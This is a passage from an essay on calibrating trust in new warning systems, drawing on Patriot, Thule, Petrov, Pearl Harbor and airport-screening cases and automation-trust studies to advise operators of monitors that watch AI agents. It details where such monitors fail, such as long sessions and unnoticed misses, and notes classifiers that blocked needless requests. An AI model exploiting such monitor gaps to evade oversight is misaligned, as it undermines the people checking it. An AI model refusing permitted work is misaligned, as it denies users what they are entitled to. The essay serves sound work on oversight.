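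The person who can withdraw the declaration should not be responsible for the launch. The Marine Corps helped set the criteria for the F-35B and then announced that its own squadron had met them. The test office could criticise the evidence, but its memo did not stop the declaration.

### Do labels invite too much reliance?

An obvious objection is that people remember the label without its limits. On the day of the F-35B declaration, AINonline's *Marines Make Fighter History, Declare F-35B Combat Capable* (2015) described it as official recognition that the aircraft was "ready for combat". One reader discussing the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused about the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. Systems officially in service can also make serious errors. In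 1960, a missile-warning radar raised a false alarm soon after entering service.

These examples show that people misread labels, but not that the labels led anyone to rely on a system too much. Some of the evidence on the F-35B suggests the opposite. POGO noted that the Marines did not plan to send the plane to Okinawa until 2017 or to deploy it on amphibious ships until 2018. The people who knew its limits seem to have been more cautious than the headlines suggested. The buyer of an AI monitor is in a worse position, because the label may be most of what they know.

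Even without a declaration, many staff who see a monitor running will assume that somebody has checked it. "Approved for alarm review until 1 March" is harder to misread than "operational" because it states the permitted use and the date when permission ends. The operator can also make the limits binding, so that a manager can cancel the manual review only if the declaration permits it, which the example above does not.

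## When were operators right or wrong to trust a new sensor?

Operators of military and security sensors have often had to act on a new system's output before anyone knew its error rates. People trusted the Patriot missile system and an airport bomb detector too soon. Officers at an American radar in Greenland and in a Soviet command bunker doubted alarms that turned out to be false. At Pearl Harbor, an officer dismissed a correct detection.

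### Patriot's reported successes in 1991

The US Army first deployed the Patriot air defence system in 1985 to shoot down aircraft, and later adapted it to shoot down short-range Soviet missiles. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Patriot could not engage Iraq's extended-range Scud missiles, which were faster. In *Operation Desert Storm*, Davis (1992) testified to Congress for GAO that the Army and its contractor changed the software in less than a week. The Army had only three of its more capable interceptors that August, and emergency production brought about 600 to the region by the end of January.

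Patriot at first seemed to do extremely well. On 15 February 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced at the Patriot factory that the system had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* reports that official estimates of the share destroyed then fell to 96%, 80%, 70% and finally 52%, and that the Army had high confidence in only 25%. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992) found strong evidence, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, that Patriot had destroyed the Scud in about 9% of engagements, and weaker evidence for another 16%.

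The early figures were so high partly because they relied on Patriot's own records. Its computer recorded a "probable kill" when an interceptor detonated near the point where the computer had calculated the Scud should be. It could not detect whether the interceptor had hit anything. The fuse could go off at up to six times the distance needed for a likely kill, and the computer would still record a success. At least 45% of the 158 interceptors went after debris or other false targets, because the badly built Scuds broke up as they fell. Interceptors that missed also self-destructed, so people on the ground saw an explosion either way.

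The Army also treated a lack of damage on the ground as evidence that crews had destroyed a warhead. But Davis reported that some units had not looked for damage, and that the main study relied on one engineer who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and reached each site days or weeks after the impact. In several cases, crews had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched.

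The House committee's comparison with Scuds that no Patriot had engaged was more useful. Some of those Scuds also broke up and landed as duds. If a Patriot had fired at them, the Army would have counted this as a sign of success.

Patriot's defenders also had a reasonable argument. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, told the committee that a Scud warhead carried enough explosive to demolish most houses. More than 30 Scuds had fallen in inhabited parts of both Israel and Saudi Arabia without causing damage on that scale, so something had apparently stopped them. Theodore Postol of MIT studied television footage and concluded that nearly all the interceptors had missed by hundreds of metres, but experts told GAO (1992) that such footage was too poor to settle whether Patriot had worked. The 9% is therefore only the share of well-documented successes. GAO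 concluded that the data needed to calculate how often Patriot worked did not exist.

An AI classifier's count of "attacks blocked" has the same weakness, because some blocked requests will be harmless and some real attacks would have failed anyway.

### A missed Scud at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, a Scud missile hit an Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not engage the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the computer kept time.

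Patriot followed a missile by predicting where it would appear next and searching only that part of the sky. The prediction depended on a clock that counted in tenths of a second, and the computer lost a little precision whenever it converted this count for use in its calculations. The error grew by about 0.0034 seconds for every hour the system stayed on. At a Scud's speed, this moved the search area by about 7 metres after one hour, 55 metres after eight and 137 metres after 20, by which point the missile was outside it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, and its search area was off by 687 metres, five times the 20-hour error.

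The Army already knew about the problem. On 11 February the Patriot project office received data recorded by Israeli crews, showing that the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Tracking failed at a 50% shift. Since the error grew steadily, officials could have calculated a limit of 20 hours, but they did not, because they assumed that nobody ran the system for that long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

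The crew could hardly have known that their quiet screen was unreliable. American commanders had decided not to use data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down, so they depended on Israeli crews for such evidence. The developers had better information but gave users a warning too vague to act on. If the vendor of an AI monitor knows it performs badly on long sessions, a specific instruction such as "restart every eight hours" or "do not rely on this after 50 steps" would help operators far more than a general caution.

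### Patriot in 2003

Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* how the Army came to rely on the system's automatic mode after 1991. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a Cold War defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, where it was much easier to mistake one kind of object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode, but the apparent successes against Scuds made that caution look unnecessary.

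By the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the Army had a new type of Patriot interceptor, and the military had spent $3 billion on the system's missile and tracking technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. Patriot itself was about 20 years old, as were some of its problems. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown that the system could misclassify what it tracked. The Army did not fully fix this or include it in operators' training. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the electronic system for telling friend from foe had done badly in many exercises. The Army still trained crews to trust the software.

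The biggest change was in the air traffic around the Patriot batteries. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the main campaign, while Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, so friendly flights outnumbered those missiles by more than 4,000 to 1.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic query, and the Patriot crew fired, killing both men on board. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that the aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery did not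 have the codes for a simpler backup query. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach their headquarters by radio through another battery. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were based on the many types available worldwide instead of those Iraq was likely to have, and the descending Tornado met them.

The crew followed their rules, but the missing reply was much weaker evidence of an enemy than it seemed. If 1% of friendly sorties had faulty identification equipment, 410 friendly flights would have been unable to reply. Even if all nine hostile missiles had come within range of the same battery, they would have made up only about 2% of the objects that did not reply. The crew therefore had to rely on the computer's definition of a threat to tell missiles from friendly aircraft, and that definition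 was too broad.

The crew had about one minute according to the Ministry of Defence, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley's 2007 report. The ministry's figure is probably better because its inquiry drew on witness statements and shared evidence with the American investigators. The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

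After this, commanders kept launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before the system fired, but that precaution also failed. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The officer either didn't know or had forgotten that the order would start an engagement. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile, and the interceptor's seeker guided it to a US Navy F/A-18, which it destroyed. A human check on an AI monitor could fail in the same way if reviewers don't know which click triggers an automatic response.

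Patriot did well against real missiles. The Defense Science Board had enough data from other sensors to judge eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth a probable success, which was much better evidence than the Army had in 1991. Nine of the 11 American engagements in the war were therefore correct. The two errors also looked rare against 41,000 sorties, a rate of about 0.005%, but each killed people on the coalition's own side. The record justified some trust in Patriot's ballistic missile alarms but none in its anti-radiation missile alarms, where the only engagement was against the Tornado.

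The Air Force responded by barring Patriot units from firing without permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often left too little time to ask. No more ballistic missiles came. Later changes gave operators more oversight and taught them to question the system's classifications, but similar incidents still occurred in operational tests. Hawley argues that crews should build up trust in small steps, learning from experience which situations the system handles well.

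### Trace portals at American airports

A trace portal blows air at a passenger standing inside it and tests the loosened particles for explosives. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began deploying these portals in January 2006, as its first new screening technology since the agency was created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. TSA stopped in June 2006 because the portals performed badly and were expensive to install, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Security* (2009).

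TSA had tested earlier models of the portal, but it deployed the models it chose without first testing them in operational conditions, even though its own guidance recommended such tests. The agency's trust therefore rested on evidence about a similar product. A company is in the same position when it buys the new version of an AI classifier after reading tests of the old one.

AviationPros' *"Puffer" Bomb Screeners a Bust* reported that 95 portals were deployed in 38 airports at a cost of $30 million, including a pilot programme. In April 2009 TSA had 90 at airports and 116 in storage. By September only 22 were left at airports and none were in storage. GAO's public report omits the test results for security reasons, so outsiders can't tell how many explosives the portals missed or how often they raised false alarms. The known harm is mostly wasted money, but it could have been much worse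 if TSA had removed other checks because of the portals.

TSA was already running seeded tests at its checkpoints. In one program, it put images of weapons and bombs on X-ray screens during ordinary screening and recorded whether the screener spotted them. In another, testers tried to carry prohibited items through. But the X-ray scores measured the screeners, and TSA did not record whether failures in its national covert tests were due to the equipment, the screener or the procedure. Officials objected that a single cause was often hard to identify, and that a badly made test item might not have warranted an alarm. Both points apply to seeded tests of an AI monitor. When a planted case gets through, the operator should record whether the monitor failed to flag it or a reviewer dismissed the flag, and check that the case was harmful.

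TSA applied the lesson to its next major purchase, body scanners, and completed operational tests in late 2009 before starting full deployment. Officials said the scanners did as well as physical pat-downs, but GAO found it unclear whether the scanners would have detected the weapon that a passenger took onto a Northwest Airlines flight that Christmas Day. The tests supported using a scanner in place of a pat-down, but they did not show whether either would stop a particular attack.

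### The Moon over Thule

In the late 1950s, the US Air Force began building a chain of radars in the far north to give 15 to 25 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack. The first site, at Thule in Greenland, reached initial operational capability on 30 September 1960 and reported an attack on 5 October.

The radar had detected the Moon as it rose over the horizon. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of a pulse. An echo from a missile 3,000 miles away takes about 0.03 seconds to return, and one from the Moon takes about 2.5 seconds. By then the radar had sent many more pulses, so the equipment matched the late echoes to recent pulses and calculated a distance that was far too short.

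In the usual account, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, the Canadian deputy commander of the joint North American air defence command, asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Khrushchev was in New York, which made a Soviet attack that day very unlikely. Slemon had no sister site to check Thule's report against, because the one in Alaska was unfinished until July 1961. Khrushchev's location was useful partly because no fault in the warning system could have affected it.

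The system's newness was also a good reason for doubt, because in five days the radar had encountered few of the natural events that might confuse it. Engineers had studied reflections from the Moon earlier that year, using a prototype in Trinidad, but this had not prevented the alarm. In January 1961, the air defence commander approved a change to the radar's frequency that he hoped would remove echoes from beyond the orbits of satellites.

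### Petrov and the Oko satellites

The Soviet military used its Oko satellites to detect American missile launches, and had put the system into full service only in 1982. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker near Moscow reported one missile coming from the United States, then four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false.

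Petrov's training had taught him that an American first strike would be massive, so five missiles made little sense. He later said the system was new and he didn't yet fully trust it, and people had already questioned its reliability. Ground radar had also found nothing after several minutes, but this was weak evidence at first because the radar could not see over the horizon. The evidence would have become stronger as any real missiles came closer.

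Some invented numbers illustrate the first of these reasons. Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of an American attack that night, and a 1 in 100 chance that the new system would raise a false alarm. If a real attack was certain to set off the alarm, the alarm would raise the chance of an attack to about 9%. Now suppose that false alarms always show a handful of missiles, but only 1 in 100 real attacks would start with so few. An alarm showing a handful of missiles is then as likely without an attack as with one, so the chance of an attack falls back to about 1 in 1,000.

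That result depends heavily on what Petrov believed about American plans. If half of all attacks would begin with a few missiles, perhaps to destroy command posts, the chance would be nearly 5%. The risk of war was also higher than usual. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack.

Investigators later found that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds during a rare alignment with their orbits. Engineers corrected the fault by checking the readings against a satellite in a different kind of orbit. Petrov's superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for not filling in the log. He said he received no reward because the incident had embarrassed the officers and scientists responsible for the system.

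### The radar at Opana

The US Army set up a mobile radar at Opana, on the northern tip of Oahu in Hawaii, in late November 1941. Crews usually ran it from 4 to 7 in the morning. On Sunday 7 December, two privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, kept it on past 7 so that Elliott could practise. At 7:02 they saw an unusually large echo more than 130 miles to the north. It came from the first wave of Japanese aircraft heading for Pearl Harbor.

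The privates telephoned the information centre, where most of the staff had left at seven. Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot on his second shift there, took the call. He knew that American B-17 bombers were due from California that morning because he had heard a radio station playing music overnight, which it did to help them navigate. He told the privates not to worry about it. The attack on the harbour began at about 7:55, roughly 35 minutes after the call.

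Tyler's explanation was plausible because a dozen B-17s were on their way, on a course close to that of the Japanese aircraft. But the privates thought they might be tracking more than 50 aircraft, and Tyler did not learn that number, which a dozen bombers could not easily have explained. An American destroyer had attacked a submarine near the harbour entrance about an hour earlier, but that report had not reached the information centre. Washington had warned commanders in Hawaii on 27 November that war might be close.

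The radar had worked, but the people using it had no good way to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and nobody had trained Tyler properly for his job. The Army did not discipline him. An earlier alarm might have saved some lives by giving gun crews time to prepare, though many of the Army's fighters were not ready to take off at short notice.

### Why some decisions were better than others

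The cases differ in what operators could check and how long they had to check it:

| Case | How new the system was | Evidence from outside it | Base rate of real threats | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | About 20 years old, but in a new setting | Very little, because of poor communications | Over 4,000 friendly sorties per ballistic missile engaged | About a minute at most |
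| Trace portals, 2006 | Chosen models had no operational tests | Results for earlier models | Extremely low | Months |
| Thule, 1960 | Five days | Khrushchev was in New York | Very low | Minutes |
| Oko, 1983 | In full service since 1982 | Ground radar found nothing | Low, but higher than usual | Minutes |
| Opana, 1941 | About two weeks at the site | Expected bombers; a submarine report that Tyler did not have | Low, but raised by the war warning | About half an hour |

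Outside evidence helped most when it could have either supported or contradicted the alarm. If Khrushchev had been in a bunker near Moscow, the alarm at Thule would have been more worrying. The bombers expected in Hawaii were weaker evidence, because Tyler would have known about them whether or not the echo was theirs. He needed a fact that would distinguish a dozen B-17s from an attack, such as the number of aircraft, which he could have learned by asking the privates on the telephone.

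A low base rate was a good reason for doubt in every case, but it was never enough to show that a warning was false. Any attack on Hawaii would have looked improbable, even on the morning it happened. Petrov's argument was stronger than Tyler's because it was about the alarm itself, which didn't look the way he expected a real attack to look. Tyler had a harmless explanation but didn't test it.

Operators have reason to doubt a new system's alarms, but they cannot safely ignore them. They should also trust the system less when it raises no alarm, which nobody in these cases seems to have considered until it was too late. The soldiers at Dhahran were as exposed to a fault in a newly adapted system as Petrov was, but they saw no alarm that would have prompted them to look for one.

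Petrov and Tyler differed most in how much harm they could have done by acting on the alarm. If Petrov had reported the attack as real, Soviet leaders might have started a nuclear war. Tyler could have asked another question or called a superior with almost no effort or risk. Under the cost rule for alarms, a 1% chance of attack was far too low for Petrov to endorse the warning, but more than enough for Tyler to make a telephone call.

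Operators who have only a minute to act mostly do what they have practised. The important decision about the Tornado came earlier, when the Army chose a broad definition of a hostile missile and taught crews to trust it. The equivalent decision for an AI monitor that can stop an agent automatically is where to set its threshold, and the operator has weeks to make it.

### The problem with famous cases

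These cases are a poor guide to how often operators should trust a new sensor, because whether people remember an alarm depends on what happened next. Suppose operators dismiss 1,000 alarms, ten of which are real. They will be right 990 times, and hardly anyone will write about it, but each of the ten mistakes may lead to an inquiry. Someone who read only the inquiries would conclude that dismissing an alarm is almost always wrong. Stories of people who prevented a disaster by ignoring a machine can mislead in the opposite direction.

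Petrov and Tyler both discounted an alarm from a new system partly because an attack seemed unlikely. Tyler would have been right if the echo at Opana had come from the B-17s, and Petrov's reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack if the United States had planned to begin a war with five missiles. The outcomes are therefore not a reason to prefer Petrov's decision, though there are other good reasons, mainly the consequences of being wrong.

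Hindsight can affect the evidence too. The public learned about Petrov only in the 1990s, so what we know of his reasons comes largely from interviews he gave when he already knew he had been right. Accounts differ on whether he told his superiors about the alarm once he had decided it was false.

Hindsight can also bias investigators. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley called this hindsight bias and doubted that the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft. His own criticism of the Army is less open to that charge because he had described the dangers of automation in a 1992 paper. By his account, a specialist on the investigation told him he had predicted everything that happened. But nobody has counted similar warnings about systems that went on to work without trouble.

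A complete count is much better evidence than a collection of stories. The 11 American Patriot engagements in 2003 include successes as well as failures, and GAO's total of 149 BioWatch alarms includes many that the public never heard about. Operators of an AI monitor can build such a record from the first day by having reviewers write down how likely they think each alarm is to be real, and why, before anyone knows the outcome.

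## How do people's trust and use of a tool change with early experience?

People often trust an automated tool before they have seen it work, then lose confidence quickly once they see it make a mistake. If they see no mistakes for a long time, they tend to check it less. Psychologists have measured these reactions, but mostly in students doing short tasks for small rewards. Only a few studies involve professionals or AI systems.

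### Trust before and after the first error

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which university students judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave its answer. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

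*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's. In the first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how business students had ranked among their classmates. Some had 15 practice rounds, in which they compared the true answers with a statistical model's predictions, their own predictions or both. Others had no practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for ten rounds.

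In the practice rounds where people saw both sets of predictions, the model was more accurate than they were, with an average error of 23 percentile points compared with their 27. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions chose it less often than people who had not. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who had seen them had an average confidence in the model of about 2.5, compared with 3.0 among people with no practice. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves.

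Three further experiments had the same result, including one in which 1,036 people estimated how US states ranked by number of airline passengers and made errors nearly twice as large as the model's. Across all the studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

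*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement. This is compatible with the 2015 paper's result if people favour an algorithm until they see it fail. The 2019 paper also notes that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as if it measured how often people use algorithms in general, a misreading that can make it seem that people dislike algorithms.

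Dietvorst's participants also had to choose either the model or the human, whereas a company with a new AI monitor can keep its manual review as well. The company's comparison is less fair in one way, though, because reviewers see the monitor's false alarms every day, but often nobody checks the reviewers' own mistakes. Participants also seemed more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's predictions instead of their own. That difference is between two separate experiments, so it is only a hint that staff may judge a monitor too harshly when it might replace their work.

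### Do false alarms make people ignore true ones?

Psychologists call the tendency to ignore alarms, or respond to them slowly, after many false ones the "cry-wolf effect". *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) studied it in 138 students who received alarms during a demanding task. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly half the alarms when half were true. The other 10% answered nearly all or nearly none.

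Matching is usually a poor strategy, though it may feel like a fair compromise. If people cannot tell true alarms from false ones, those who answer 75% of the alarms will ignore a quarter of the real emergencies. Under the cost rule for alarms, alarms with the same chance of being real deserve the same response, so responding is worthwhile either every time or never.

The agent monitor in the earlier example raises 1,019 alarms a day, 19 of them true. If reviewers matched their response rate to that precision, they would open about 19 alarms a day and find a true one roughly every three days. Nobody in the experiment faced alarms this unreliable, so the exact figures are speculative. A team too small to read every alarm would do much better starting with the highest-scoring ones than skipping alarms at random.

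Air traffic controllers seem to have kept responding to true alerts despite many false ones. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed aircraft tracks around 495 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 45% were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reached the same conclusion from 497 alerts at five facilities. It also found that aircraft came too close no more often where false alerts were more common. The two papers share most of their authors and use very similar data, so together they provide little more evidence than one study.

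The controllers did better than the students, but about 55% of their alerts were true, which is close to the middle condition in the student experiment, so the reliability of the alerts does not explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that controllers could see the aircraft on radar and judge the danger for themselves. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They were also trained professionals, and ignoring a true alert could have led to a collision. The students had a separate task competing for their attention and much less to lose. Wickens and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they observed normal work instead of running an experiment.

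Reviewers of AI alarms may be more like the controllers if they can quickly read the transcript behind an alarm, but they will be more like the students if the transcript is thousands of steps long or the vendor does not show it.

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of 315 conflict alerts recorded over 11 months in West African upper airspace, argues that a cry-wolf effect might still occur in air traffic control where false alerts are frequent and sound the same as other alarms. An AI monitor that uses one notification for every kind of problem could have the same weakness, because false alarms about minor problems would also teach reviewers to ignore alarms about serious ones.

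### Why trust in silences is harder to lose

Meyer distinguishes compliance with warnings from reliance on their absence, using the example of a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburettor. A pilot complies by acting when the light comes on, and relies on it by not looking for ice while it is off. False alarms most directly reduce compliance, and misses most directly reduce reliance.

Compliance with a tool's alerts and reliance on the tool can change in opposite directions. In a study by Wickens and colleagues, air traffic controllers complied less with alerts but relied on the system more when a conflict between aircraft was harder to visualise. They seem to have accepted the absence of an alert in the cases where they were least able to check whether it was correct.

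The effects of false alarms and misses overlap. In some laboratory experiments, false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses mainly reduced reliance. A team annoyed by false alarms may therefore start reading more unflagged sessions, which would be useful, or may stop paying attention to the monitor.

Reviewers find out about a monitor's false alarms but may never find out about its misses. Experience will therefore mostly reduce their trust in its alarms, even if the monitor is equally bad in both respects. Their trust that no alarm means no problem can stay high because they see nothing that contradicts it.

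Competing tasks make this worse. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency, which is insufficient checking of an automated system. It occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Experts become complacent as well as beginners, as the professional Patriot crews did when they came to rely on automatic mode, and simple practice does not eliminate the problem.

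The review also covers automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, or follow the aid's wrong advice. Training and instructions do not prevent this bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals. A company therefore cannot assume that a second reviewer will catch what the first missed, especially if both have seen the monitor's verdict.

### One mistake in 14 images

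Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine that they were military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Each person saw an AI classifier label 14 images. It made no mistakes for some people and one for the rest, a false alarm at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. An earlier group of participants had judged which mistakes were mild and which were severe. Everyone then rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5.

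Average trust was lowest, at 2.72, when the classifier ended with a severe mistake, compared with 3.35 when it ended with a mild one. The comments suggest that moderators, at least, found a mistake at the start easier to forgive. One participant first thought the tool was bad, then changed their mind as it got everything else right.

The researchers concluded that people are less forgiving when the stakes are high, but the evidence for this is weak. Among the military participants, a severe mistake at the end reduced trust by 0.85 points compared with no mistake. The drop among the moderators was 0.55 points and not statistically significant, but each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people. The setting had no significant overall effect when tested directly. The combined effect of timing and severity also weakened and was no longer significant when the researchers left out the groups that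 saw no mistakes.

The study measured what people said after one short session, not whether they would have acted on the next alarm. It also included no missed problems, so it gives no evidence about how much people trust a tool when it raises no alarm. The effect of timing still matters to anyone who surveys reviewers about a new tool, because the answers may depend heavily on what happened shortly before the survey.

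### Measuring trust while people work

CRiDiT, the chatbot that Ding and colleagues built to track trust calibration, keeps two scores between 0 and 1. The trustworthiness score starts at 0.925, the underlying language model's result on a general knowledge benchmark, and changes when a human observer records something good or bad about an answer. The trust score depends mostly on whether the user accepts each answer and slightly on the user's ratings. If the scores differ by more than a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, the chatbot shows a standard message. The message advises users who seem to trust the chatbot too much to verify its output, and encourages those who seem to trust it too little to rely on it.

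The researchers tried it with 15 people, who worked through a total of 144 steps in hiring, financial or legal tasks. Observers secretly introduced flaws into some of the answers, and in 16 of 25 cases the trust score did not change afterwards. The standard message also had little effect. It appeared alone in 26 steps where people seemed to trust the chatbot too much, and the trust score stayed the same in 21 of them.

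People may have overlooked the flaws, but the score may also be too crude to show whether they noticed. It would barely have changed for someone who became suspicious but still accepted the answer. The message may also have appeared too often to be useful, since the gap was large enough to trigger a response at 72% of steps. All 15 people appeared to begin with too little trust simply because their opening scores averaged 0.66 and the benchmark was 0.925.

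The researchers set the strictest threshold for legal work, where they judged the risk highest, but the program intervened least often there because the gaps between people's trust and the trustworthiness score were smaller. Correcting an answer narrowed the gap in all six cases where trust seemed too high, partly because every correction automatically raised the trustworthiness score. In three of the six cases, the person's trust also rose.

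CRiDiT has shown that a program can record these changes step by step, but not that its warnings improve calibration. The observers chose when to intervene, often after trust had fallen, and there was no comparison group. An operator can measure calibration for a monitor's alarms more simply by having reviewers write down how likely each alarm is to be real, then comparing those estimates with the results of the investigations.

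### Which early experiences mislead

A lucky first week is most likely to mislead people who already trusted the tool. If a classifier has a precision of 25%, about one team in ten would see at least three true alarms among the first five and get the impression that most alarms are real. A monitor with a recall of 80% has an 11% chance of catching all ten seeded cases in its first week. The team may then remember the good start and treat later failures as exceptions.

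One vivid failure can have the opposite effect, but that reaction is not always irrational. The cause of a failure often matters more than how shocking it was. If a monitor has missed three of 300 seeded tests and then misses another, its observed miss rate rises only from 1% to 1.3%. But if an investigation finds that the monitor cannot read anything after the first hour of a session, the miss has exposed a large gap in coverage, much as the clock fault at Dhahran did. A failure deserves extra weight for being recent only if the monitor or the model it checks has changed since the earlier successes.

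A long quiet period is probably the most dangerous experience for an operator, because it gives nobody a reason to investigate. A monitor's recall can fall by almost half with little visible change in its daily alarms, and busy people will probably be checking it less by then.

### Which aids change how people use a tool

In the soldier-spotting studies by Dzindolet and colleagues, people who knew why the aid might err trusted it and relied on it more, even when the extra trust was unwarranted. Similarly, a vendor who explains that a monitor struggles with sarcasm may reassure customers without improving the monitor. An explanation is more useful if it also includes how often the error occurs and which cases operators should check by hand.

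Giving people some control over a tool can also make them use it more. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. A company could let reviewers adjust a monitor's threshold within narrow limits, though each change would make the monitor's past performance less relevant.

The evidence from air traffic control suggests that seeing the raw data helps people judge an alarm for themselves. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 208 and 163 people, who used automated snowfall forecasts to decide whether to close a school. The forecasts were 70% or 90% reliable, and only some people saw the data behind them. Access to the data, the forecasts' reliability and the kind of error all affected how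 people used the forecasts. In one experiment the forecasts failed because the weather was hard to predict, and in the other because the algorithm had miscalculated.

It is less clear whether showing people a tool's error rate is enough. Dietvorst and colleagues let people compare a forecasting model's errors with their own over 10 or 15 rounds, and many still rejected the model even though it was more accurate. They saw only individual results, so a summary such as "the model's errors are half as large as yours" might have worked better. CRiDiT displayed its scores to everyone, so its trial could not show whether seeing them helped.

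Practice with failures is the training most likely to make people check a tool more. In a 2008 experiment with a simulated process control system, participants who experienced rare failures of a decision aid during training were less complacent afterwards, although some complacency remained. This is compatible with the finding that simple practice does not help, because practice with a reliable tool may include no failures.

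Operators can continue this kind of practice after training by placing known harmful cases among the alarms reviewers read. If a team reads 200 of the example monitor's alarms a day, about four will be true. Adding 20 planted cases would raise the share of harmful cases from 2% to about 11%, which gives reviewers more reason to read each one carefully. The operator would have to exclude the planted cases when calculating the monitor's precision, and make them realistic enough that reviewers cannot tell them from real alarms.

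## How have operators' reports corrected new tools?

People who use a new tool every day often find its faults before its developer does. Their reports lead to a repair only if someone who can change the tool believes them, and users can report only the faults they notice. American submarine crews spent almost two years getting the Navy to fix their torpedoes. Pilots and air traffic controllers were taken more seriously when they complained about a new collision alarm. In 2026, Anthropic narrowed the safety classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 twice within three months of release, after many complaints about needless blocks, but its published figures don't show whether the classifiers now miss more of what they should block.

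### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the US Navy's newest submarine torpedo when the country entered the Second World War in December 1941. Its Mark 6 exploder could sense a ship's magnetic field as the torpedo passed underneath. An explosion under the keel could break it, so one torpedo might sink a ship whose armoured sides would survive a direct hit. If the torpedo struck the hull instead, a contact mechanism was supposed to set it off.

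Engineers at Newport, Rhode Island, developed the exploder in extreme secrecy and first tried it in May 1926 with two torpedoes, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Cox (2017), in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, writes that the Navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target before the war, because torpedoes were expensive and scarce. Testers used exercise torpedoes with an upward-looking camera in place of the magnetic sensor, and counted each pass under the target as a success. They learned that the torpedo could get beneath a ship, but not whether it would explode there. A developer would make the same mistake by checking that an AI monitor received every transcript but never checking which ones it flagged.

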